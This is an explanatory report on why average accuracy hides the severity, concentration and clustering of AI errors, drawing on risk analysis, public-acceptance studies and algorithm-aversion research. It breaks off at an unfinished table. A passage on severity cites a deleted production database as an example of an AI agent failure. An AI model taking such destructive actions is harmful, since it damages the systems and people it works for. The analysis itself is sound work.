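# Average accuracy and tail risk in judging whether an AI tool is safe enough

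## What does an average accuracy score leave out?

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now answer health questions, draft hospital records, write software and make purchases for their users. They are right most of the time, but their failures are hard to predict and a few do serious damage. People deciding whether such a tool is safe enough to use, sell or permit usually start from its average accuracy, the share of test questions or tasks it gets right, with every error counted equally. These questions or tasks typically come from a benchmark, a fixed set that developers use to score and compare AI systems.

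An average accuracy score leaves out how serious the errors are. Two tools can both score 95% even if one makes only trivial errors and the other sometimes makes lethal ones. A buyer therefore can't use the score to predict the consequences of the errors, and a patient who asks about a drug dose can't use it to tell whether that one answer is right. The score is also not enough for a regulator, who has to consider everyone who will use the tool, including the few people an error could badly injure.

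A buyer may also use a tool on different tasks from those used to measure its accuracy. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Workado had sold a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In independent testing, it was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, about as good as tossing a coin. According to the complaint, the tool's model could classify only academic writing effectively, so the advertised figure was of little use, even as a rough guide, to a customer checking blog posts.

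### Weighing errors

Severity is how much harm one error does. A misspelled name in an email is an error of low severity, and a tenfold overdose is one of high severity. To get from errors to harm, analysts multiply the probability of each kind of error by its severity and add up the products. The total is the expected harm:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that a query produces an error of kind 1, s₁ is the severity of that error, and so on for the other kinds. When the harm is financial, expected harm is the average loss per query over a very long run of queries. When the harm is injury or a false accusation, somebody first has to put the different harms on a common scale, and much disagreement about safety starts with that step. The European Union's AI Act also uses probability and severity, defining risk as a "combination" of the two, according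 to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act does not require anyone to multiply them, so two people can accept the legal definition and still rank the same pair of tools differently.

One reason to depart from plain multiplication is tail risk, the risk from outcomes that are rare but far worse than the typical one. The name comes from graphs of losses, where the rare, very large losses form a long, thin tail at one end.

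An average accuracy score leaves out per-query reliability, which is the probability that the system is right on a particular query. A tool with 95% average accuracy may be nearly certain to name the capital of France correctly but have only an even chance of being right about an unusual drug interaction. A patient asking about that interaction needs to know how reliable the tool is on that question.

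### A worked example

Tool A errs on 5% of queries, and each error costs $2. Tool B errs on 2%. Nearly all of B's errors also cost $2, but one query in 100,000 costs $5,000. The expected cost per query is then:

Tool A: 0.05 × $2 = $0.10

Tool B: 0.01999 × $2 + 0.00001 × $5,000 = about $0.09

B has better accuracy and a lower expected cost than A. But over a million queries, B causes about ten losses of $5,000, while A causes none. These losses account for one in every 2,000 of B's errors and more than half of its total cost.

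B's cost advantage is also fragile. If the true number of $5,000 losses were twelve per million queries, the two tools would cost practically the same, and at thirteen B would be more expensive. Few people can estimate such a rare event that precisely. Even if ten is the correct long-run average, B would be the more expensive tool by chance in about one in four runs of a million queries, assuming its errors occur independently.

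Investors met this problem long before buyers of AI did, with portfolios that do well in most months and terribly in a few. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked out how to choose a portfolio by its worst losses. Their method starts from a probability level β, often 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The value at risk is the lowest amount that the loss will stay within with probability β. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the cases beyond that point, which is to say in the worst 1 − β of cases:

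CVaR = (sum of probability × loss over the worst 1 − β of cases) ÷ (1 − β)

With β at 0.99, the value at risk is $2 for both tools, since at least 99% of queries cost $2 or less with either. It is still $2 for both at 0.99999. CVaR differs between the tools even with β at 0.99. A's worst 1% of queries all cost $2, so their mean is $2. Out of a million queries, B's worst 1% are ten that cost $5,000 and 9,990 that cost $2, so their mean is about $7.

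There is a technical wrinkle. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that losses vary smoothly, whereas the losses here come in lumps of $2 and $5,000. Many of B's errors tie at $2, and the calculation has to take in just enough of them to fill the worst 1%. A second formula from the same paper handles this without any sorting:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all choices of α, of α + (mean of the loss in excess of α) ÷ (1 − β)

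The excess counts as zero whenever the loss is below α. For Tool B, the smallest value occurs at α = $2, where it equals $2 + (0.00001 × $4,998) ÷ 0.01, again about $7. An analyst can apply this formula to a sample of observed or simulated losses if the sample includes some of the rare large ones.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Expected cost per query | $0.10 | about $0.09 |
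| Losses of $5,000 in a million queries | none | about 10 |
| Mean loss in the worst 5% of queries | $2.00 | about $1.80 |
| Mean loss in the worst 1% | $2.00 | about $7.00 |
| Mean loss in the worst 0.01% | $2.00 | about $502 |

B scores better when the average covers more than roughly the worst 4.5% of queries, and A scores better when it covers less. CVaR measures performance in the tail, but someone still has to decide how much of the tail should count.

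### Four things the average hides

Most obviously, an average accuracy score leaves out severity. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of researchers sent to the US standards institute NIST, contrasts an answer in the wrong format with a deleted production database. Each counts as one failure in an accuracy score. Using expected harm instead only partly fixes this, because it treats one loss of $5,000 as equal to 2,500 losses of $2. A customer who cannot afford to lose $5,000 has good reason to object to that.

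Errors also fall on some people more than others. A tool can be 99% accurate for nine users in ten and 59% accurate for the tenth, and still average 95%. The tenth user may write in a less common language or have an unusual illness. Sometimes the person affected by an error didn't choose the tool, as when a hospital uses it to save clerical time and a patient ends up with a false entry in their file.

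An average accuracy score also leaves out whether errors are predictable. Suppose a translation tool fails on every legal contract but nothing else, and contracts are 5% of an office's documents. The office can send its contracts to a human translator. If the tool instead failed on a random 5% of documents, its accuracy would be the same, but the office would have to check every document to catch the errors. Predictability depends partly on consistency, which is whether a system gets the same result when it repeats a task. A tool's stated confidence could also warn of errors if it had both calibration, so that answers given with, for example, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A tool with both could abstain, meaning decline to answer or pass the case to a person, when an error is too likely. According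 to Princeton University researchers, most current AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) cannot yet tell which tasks they will fail.

An average also leaves out whether errors happen together. B's ten large losses could be spread over a year or all happen on the morning after a software update. The average is the same, but a small firm that could absorb a $5,000 loss every month or so might not survive losing $50,000 in a day. Correlated failures are errors that affect many users or cases at once because they share a cause, such as the same model. A thousand offices that rely on one model can easily make the same mistake in the same week, which seldom happens with a thousand human clerks.

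### Small rates and large numbers

An error rate that looks negligible in one office can mean a great many errors in a product that millions of people use. People sent about 2.5 billion messages a day to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If, hypothetically, one message in 1,000 got a wrong answer, that would be 2.5 million wrong answers a day. A failure that affected one message in 100,000, as Tool B's expensive error does, would occur 25,000 times a day, and one that affected one in a million would occur 2,500 times. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users then. By August 2026 it had more than 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

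A rate alone does not show how many people are involved. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. If each person asked one question and one answer in 100,000 led to serious harm, 99.999% of answers would be free of serious harm, but 3,000 people would be seriously harmed every week. This count does not prove that the tool does more harm than good, because some of those people would otherwise have had a worse answer or none. A fair judgment also needs a human baseline, which is the performance of the people whose work the tool would do.

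Scale also matters, because a small share of a large user base can be many people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. A bad answer could harm them severely, though OpenAI did not say that they all got one. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a chatbot went from answering all of those messages well to answering all of them badly, its average accuracy over all messages would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, for example from 95% to 94.95%.

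### Who sees which errors

Users, companies and regulators each see a different part of this distribution of errors. A user sees mainly the answers to their own queries. Someone who puts 1,000 queries to Tool B has a 99% chance of never encountering the $5,000 error. That user will pay about $40 for mistakes, compared with about $100 for a user of Tool A, and will reasonably think B is the better tool. Users learn about the tail mostly from other people's stories, which can weigh heavily if the harm is a dread risk, meaning one that feels uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal. A bad experience can also set off algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm that performs at least as well as a human, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

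The company behind the tool has the totals. If Tool B handled a million queries a day, its maker would have about ten $5,000 failures daily to learn from, but staff would have to find them among 20,000 errors, most of which nobody reports. OpenAI describes this difficulty in its own monitoring, where small differences in how it measures extremely rare conversations can change the result considerably. It compares the task to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill, a test that is right 99% of the time will flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI therefore also runs tests before release on conversations that its staff select because they are likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests help the company improve the model, but they do not measure how often a severe error reaches a user.

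Regulators mostly see advertised figures, complaints and reports of harm. They can require proof, as the FTC did when its final order against Workado barred the company from making claims about how well its AI detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Such evidence is hard to get for very low error rates. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that makes AI documentation tools for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system makes up. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas called the company's error figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported, while Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. A hospital could not have settled the dispute with a spot check. If one document in 100,000 contained a severe error, a reviewer who read 1,000 documents would have a 99% chance of finding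 none. If the true rate were ten times as high, that chance would still be about 90%.

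## What makes a risk acceptable to the public?

A company can calculate the expected harm from its tool without knowing how much harm the public will accept. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, engineers and psychologists studied this question, often worded as "how safe is safe enough?", for power stations, aircraft and cars. Some examined the risks people already took, and others asked people what risks they would accept. Researchers now studying public views of AI mostly ask people too, so they face the same difficulties as the earlier work.

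### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles, argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society finds an acceptable balance between benefit and harm by trial, error and correction. If that is right, accident records should show which risks the public accepts. Starr wrote that this approach, known as revealed preferences, assumes that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths and that those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept later.

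Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit from various activities and plotted one against the other. He separated voluntary risks, which people choose to run, from involuntary ones, which others impose on them. He concluded that the public was willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the death rate from disease.

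Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results, although other writers often quoted Starr's as if they were laws of behaviour. In the new fits, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between them could not be constant, at 1,000 or any other value.

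The data were too limited to support any of these curves. Starr had only four points for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so Otway and Cohen dropped that point, leaving three. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that calculating the benefit from the industry's output gives at most $100.

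They agreed that choice and control affect what people accept, but doubted that anyone could put a number on the effect from such data. Their more basic objection was that accident records reflect actual risks, while people act on the risks they perceive, and often for other reasons too. For example, car travel spread in the United States as it became safer, which Starr took as a sign that people had judged the risk acceptable. But incomes rose about fourfold over the same period, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

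### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published a study of what makes a risk acceptable to the public. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. Some ranked 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, by the risk of dying. Others ranked them by the benefit to society. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial.

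All participants then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, could be higher, or should be lower, and if lower, how many times safer the item would have to be. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives an acceptable level of risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans in August 2013. For example, participants who judged risk gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.

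In half of their judgments, the 1978 participants thought that the risk should be lower, and they called it acceptable in only 40%. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's method, which treats existing levels of risk as accepted by society. The results gave more support to Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk for more benefit. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, although the correlations were modest, at 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits.

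Fischhoff and colleagues also wanted to know why some risks seem worse than others. Participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm follows
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well scientists know it
- how far skill or care can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
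- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in a larger set of ratings. They found two. One was dread, which was high for risks that were likely to be fatal, that people feared on a gut level and that could kill many at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which was high for risks that were new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored very high on both.

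### What had changed by 2013

Thirty-five years later, Fox-Glassman and Weber found nearly the same ranking of risks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the nine ratings, but dread had become more important and included more characteristics. The table gives each characteristic's loading on the dread factor, which measures how closely the two are related, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always move together).

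| Characteristic | Loading in 1978 | Loading in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Kills many at once | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Share of all variation that the factor explains | 21% | 37% |

By 2013, the risks people dreaded were also the ones they could not control or had not chosen. This may not reflect a change in public attitudes, since Slovic and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in the 1980s. Some technologies did change rank, with nuclear power falling to tenth place on unfamiliarity and vaccinations rising on both factors.

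People had also become more tolerant. They called the present risk acceptable in 66% of judgments and wanted it lower in 26%. Many of the 30 items had become safer since 1978, and the new participants, recruited online, were more varied than the League members. Each study had about 75 people, too few to separate these explanations.

Unlike in 1978, acceptable risk did not rise with perceived benefit, and people did not ask for larger safety improvements in the things they considered most dangerous. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet participants on average wanted little or no reduction in that risk. Dread and unfamiliarity together explained about 60% of the variation in perceived risk but only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk, where dread had no statistically significant effect of its own. Dread is therefore a fairly good guide to how dangerous people think something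 is but a poor one to whether they will tolerate it.

Neither study included AI on its list. Its place would probably depend on who was answering. An office worker who chooses to use a chatbot and checks its output takes a voluntary risk and has some control over it, while a patient whose hospital uses the same model to write its records has no choice or control.

### Fifty deaths together or fifty apart

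Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, asked whether 50 deaths in separate car accidents are equivalent to 50 deaths in one plane crash, to show how experts and the public judge risk differently. Experts tend to equate risk with the expected number of deaths per year, which makes the two cases equal. Many other people also care about dread, fairness, control and the potential for catastrophe.

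Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year in separate accidents, and another has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once. Both kill an average of 100 people a year. In most years the second kills nobody, but it can wipe out a town, including the people who would have cared for the injured and bereaved.

The probability of the catastrophe is also much harder to check than a steady toll of 100 deaths a year, which officials can count. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100, there is a 61% probability of getting through 50 years without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 50, which would double the expected deaths, that probability is still 36%. Fifty years without a disaster would not settle which figure was right, so a cautious person has reason to allow for the worse one.

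Other reasons for fearing catastrophes have less to do with the hazard. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. In 2013, participants gave private flying, handguns and skiing much higher ratings for killing many people at once than participants had in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that a plane had crashed in San Francisco and a gunman had killed several people in Florida only weeks before the 2013 ratings, and that newspaper readers had recently seen a prominent feature about a fatal avalanche.

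People also have trouble with very small numbers. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, argued that individuals struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times as large. If both feel tiny but frightening, a government that follows public feeling may spend its money on the smaller one. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discussed the resulting charge that officials overreact to nuclear accidents and chemical disasters and neglect voluntary risks. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, blamed a vicious circle in which public misperception leads Congress to overreact and regulators to chase negligible risks. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants set consistent priorities.

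Kunreuther and Slovic accepted that technical analysis is vital but denied that it could settle disputes about risk. Even a count of deaths involves a choice of measure. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer the first measure, while a union leader may prefer the second. Kunreuther and Slovic argued that since neither measure is wrong, the people affected should have a say in the choice.

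Some of Kunreuther and Slovic's own evidence is a reason to be cautious about public preferences. They describe a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. When the researchers gave the chances of survival, 18% chose radiation. When they gave the same figures as chances of dying, 44% did, and doctors were as susceptible as everyone else. (Kunreuther and Slovic's paper reverses the two percentages.) If people's preferences change with the wording, it is hard to defend them as considered values.

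Correcting someone's facts can help show whether their view of a risk comes from bias or from their values. Someone who fears flying more than driving because they think planes kill more people each year is mistaken, and may change their mind after seeing the figures. But a person who knows the figures may still be willing to pay more to prevent one crash that kills 50 people than to prevent 50 separate deaths, and that preference is not a mistake about probability. Whether a regulator should act on it is an ethical question that can't be settled by comparing expected deaths alone.

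### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports that 94% of 933 Australians in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares this standard with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the standard.

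Noetel puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He cites forecasters who put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, so the figure of 4,000 must come from somewhere else.

The likely source is Noetel's comparison of AI with five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day, or one every four hours (six a day). With about 300 people on each plane, these crashes would kill between 550,000 and 660,000 people a year, roughly 4,000 times aviation's 150 annual deaths.

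Getting from a 2% chance of catastrophe to 600,000 deaths a year requires spreading the expected deaths over the roughly 75 years to 2100. The total is 45 million, which is 2% of 2.25 billion, so the calculation seems to assume a catastrophe that would kill more than a quarter of humanity. Noetel also gives a ratio of 30,000 based on the views of AI experts. If that ratio goes with the 12% forecast, the same steps give 2.8 billion deaths, so the two ratios are roughly consistent.

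The ratio depends heavily on the unit of comparison, as it did with the coal mines. The next table keeps the same assumptions (a 2% chance of 2.25 billion deaths in a population of 8 billion) and changes only the measure.

| What is compared | Aviation | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight with the chance of any catastrophe by 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 150 | 600,000 | 4,000 |
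| One person's risk of death over 75 years, with 2 flights a year | 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 180 | about 1,100 |
| The same, with 20 flights a year | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 180 | about 110 |

The top row compares one person's risk on one trip with the probability of an event that could happen once in a lifetime and would affect everybody, so the comparison is not meaningful. The other rows at least use the same unit for both risks, and AI comes out far worse in all of them. If the forecasts are about right, the direction of Noetel's claim holds, but "4,000 times" is only one of several defensible numbers.

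The forecasts are the weaker half of the comparison. Aviation's death rate comes from counting deaths over a great many flights, whereas the figure for AI is a judgment about something that has never happened. The image of daily plane crashes hides this difference. The 2% forecast implies a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2100 and a small chance that billions die. Converting that into a steady 600,000 deaths a year treats tail risk as ordinary expected harm. The research on dread gives good reason to think that the public does not see the two as equal, and many people might well consider the single catastrophe worse.

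Respondents who said that "AI systems" should be as safe as planes may have been thinking of a medical chatbot or a self-driving car rather than human extinction. In an October 2025 poll of 1,413 Australians by the research company Roy Morgan, 75% said that AI does not present a risk of human extinction in the next two decades.

Other answers in the same survey make it harder to read the 94% as a firm limit. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, but up to half might accept a risk far greater than that of a flight if the reward were large enough. 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. People seem to want AI to be very safe, but how much risk they will accept depends on what they are offered in exchange.

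### Ordinary errors at work and at home

Most people who use AI tools encounter wrong answers far more often than catastrophes. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked adults in four English-speaking countries how important accurate output from their AI tools was. Among the 170 people who answered for both settings, 24.1% called accuracy "extremely important" at work and 8.8% in their personal lives. Including those who answered "very important" raises the shares to 67.0% and 32.9%.

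The gap is large, and it appears within individuals. Twenty-nine people gave the top rating only for work, and three only for personal life. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that people are stricter where they are accountable and where mistakes can damage a reputation or cost money. But the survey did not separate different personal uses, so "personal life" covers both a film recommendation and a question about chest pain. Respondents may have been thinking mostly of minor errors when they rated it.

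The researchers also did not define "accurate" or ask what error rate people would accept. Someone who answers "extremely important" might tolerate one error in 20 or none. The fieldwork took place in September 2024, so the answers reflect experience with much older tools. The sample is also puzzling, because about 86% of the 300 participants answered each question, so at least 215 should have answered both.

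Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran a far larger study. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), an AI system interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability, including made-up facts and the effort of checking for them, was the most common concern, at 26.7%. Jobs and the economy followed at 22.3%, and 6.7% mentioned existential risk, such as AI becoming uncontrollable or causing human extinction.

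These percentages count how many people raised a concern, not how much it mattered to them. Respondents mentioned 2.3 concerns on average, and for many, unreliability was not the main one. Worry about jobs predicted someone's overall attitude to AI better than worry about unreliability did. A person annoyed by invented citations every week and a person who fears extinction each count once, so the ranking cannot show that the public cares more about frequent small errors than about rare disasters.

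In Anthropic's study, 37% of participants discussed, at some point in the interview, how AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of that group had seen the problem first-hand. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen it first-hand, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. The interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, and all of the participants had found enough value in the tool to keep using it, so people who gave up on AI after a bad error are largely missing.

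### What people say and what they do

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that half of Australians use AI regularly although their trust in it is low. Their use shows that they find AI worth having given what they know, which is a much weaker form of acceptance than Starr might have inferred. Some use it because their employer expects it, and few can know how often a tool makes a rare, severe error that they have never encountered.

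Survey answers can fill part of this gap. They can reveal objections from people who have no practical way to refuse a technology and identify the qualities that make a risk seem worse. The ranking of 30 risks barely changed between 1978 and 2013, so such judgments can last for decades. Surveys can also reveal mixed feelings that usage figures don't show. In a 2025 poll across 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of respondents said that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said that they make them nervous. Both shares had risen since the year before.

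Surveys are much less suited to setting a numerical safety limit. Respondents can demand that a tool be as safe as an airliner without giving anything up, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Researchers who want a usable number, whether for chatbots or for self-driving cars, have to tell respondents how much money, delay or lost benefit the extra safety would involve, and then check that their answers stay consistent when the same odds are expressed differently.

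## Do people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans?

The Australian survey compared AI with commercial flying, but for most AI tools it is more natural to compare them with humans. Many people refuse a machine even when its error rate is the same as a human's. This seems inconsistent if, for example, a hospital already accepts that rate from its radiologists. How strongly people refuse depends on the task and on whether they see the human or the machine as the normal choice.

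### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read facts about real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among their classmates for later success. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made predictions. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. They earned $1 for each forecast, out of ten, that came within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

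Before choosing, one group of participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off each one was. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

People's errors in this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's, so the model was the better bet. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing human errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on a human. The result held when participants chose between the model and a stranger, and when they predicted how US states ranked by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better in the practice round.

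The researchers also asked participants in the first experiment how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles. The last row of the table gives the true figures, calculated from the average bonuses.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
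| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share | 18% | 14% |

People started out with far too high an opinion of the model, so they were right to lose some confidence in it but wrong to become so reluctant to bet on it. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts still gave the model slightly better odds on average, but they were much less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it make mistakes. Across the studies, most participants who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human. They didn't do so in the hope of a perfect forecast, because every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked thought the model was more likely to produce one.

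### Acceptable errors in a radiology department

A bet shows which forecaster someone prefers but not what error rate they would tolerate. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) studied tolerated error rates in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* Their hospital in Copenhagen had just started using an AI tool that checks knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, and the tool misclassified the first patient. At a morning conference in February 2022, they asked staff how often radiologists and radiographers may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often AI may. The mean answers were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

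These are the views of 44 employees of one radiology department, including secretaries and administrators. No patients took part, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The errors were also fairly minor, since a wrong reading might lead to an unnecessary scan but would not threaten anyone's life. Later writers have nonetheless quoted the two figures as acceptable error rates for radiology in general.

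In an earlier test against experts, the tool erred in 13% of cases, while human readers err in 10% to 14% of cases on a similar task. By the staff's answers, most human readers could therefore keep working, but a tool with a similar error rate would be rejected.

Doctors in other specialties also hold AI tools to a high standard. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered eye, skin and cancer specialists as well as radiologists, 64% of respondents said that an AI tool for screening would have to outperform the average specialist, and 80% said the same of a tool that advises a specialist on a diagnosis. Respondents may have asked more of the advisory tool, even though a doctor is there to catch its mistakes, because specialists see little point in advice that is worse than their own judgment.

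### How safe a self-driving car has to be

The largest of these studies concerns cars. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 4,566 people in three studies. They registered their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data.

In the first study, 1,745 Americans imagined ordering a ride from Uber or Lyft. Half considered a self-driving car, and the other half considered a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated. They set the minimum safety they would accept on a scale from 0%, meaning as many accidents as the average driver, to 100%, meaning none. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

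The 11% alone is not evidence of a double standard, because people were at least as reluctant to ride with a human driver who was only 10% safer than average. But when the car and the human driver were both 75% or 90% safer than average, significantly fewer people accepted the car.

Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they do, and the median answer was 66%. Someone who really drives that well would be less safe in a car only 10% safer than average, so it makes sense for them to refuse it. Most people cannot be that much better than average, but they seem to choose as if they were. Those who rated themselves safer than a given level were much less likely to accept a car at that level.

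The scale in the first study had no option for driving worse than average. The second study, with 896 Americans, used percentiles instead, so a score of 75 meant safer than 75% of drivers. The median respondent claimed to be at the 76th percentile, and people again demanded more of cars than of human drivers at all but the lowest levels of safety. However, the question was confusing because it explained safety as a percentage cut in the lifetime chance of dying in a crash, then asked for an answer in percentiles. A driver who is safer than 79% of others does not necessarily have 79% fewer accidents.

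The third study, with 1,925 online workers, tested whether overconfidence causes the strict demands. Half of the participants first read that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. This lowered their average rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also made them less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly. Across all participants, the average minimum they would accept was the 79th percentile for self-driving cars and the 68th for human drivers. Overconfidence therefore explains part of people's strictness about human drivers, but probably little of their strictness about self-driving cars.

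The questions were hypothetical, and the timing may have affected the answers. Shariff and colleagues ran the third study in May 2018, soon after a self-driving Uber killed someone in Arizona. They cite polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. People who have since ridden in such cars, or read their crash records, may answer differently.

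Companies could make people stricter still by selling the cars mainly on safety. People react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them. In one experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. A company that promises safety above all may therefore face more anger after a crash than one that promises an easier commute.

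### When people prefer the algorithm

In other experiments, people have favoured the machine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included estimating a number from an image and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, and ignoring the algorithm made their forecasts less accurate.

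These results are more compatible with algorithm aversion than the names suggest. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts were also more confident in the model than in the human. Those who saw the model's errors turned against it. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI. They proposed that people do so only when they think AI is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. For example, a patient may believe that AI is better at spotting skin cancer but still want a doctor, because medical decisions seem to require an understanding of the patient's own circumstances (MIT Sloan, *Why our minds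 sometimes say no*, 2025).

The next table shows the average preference in each situation as Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The data come from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI. Researchers usually consider 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
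|---|---|---|
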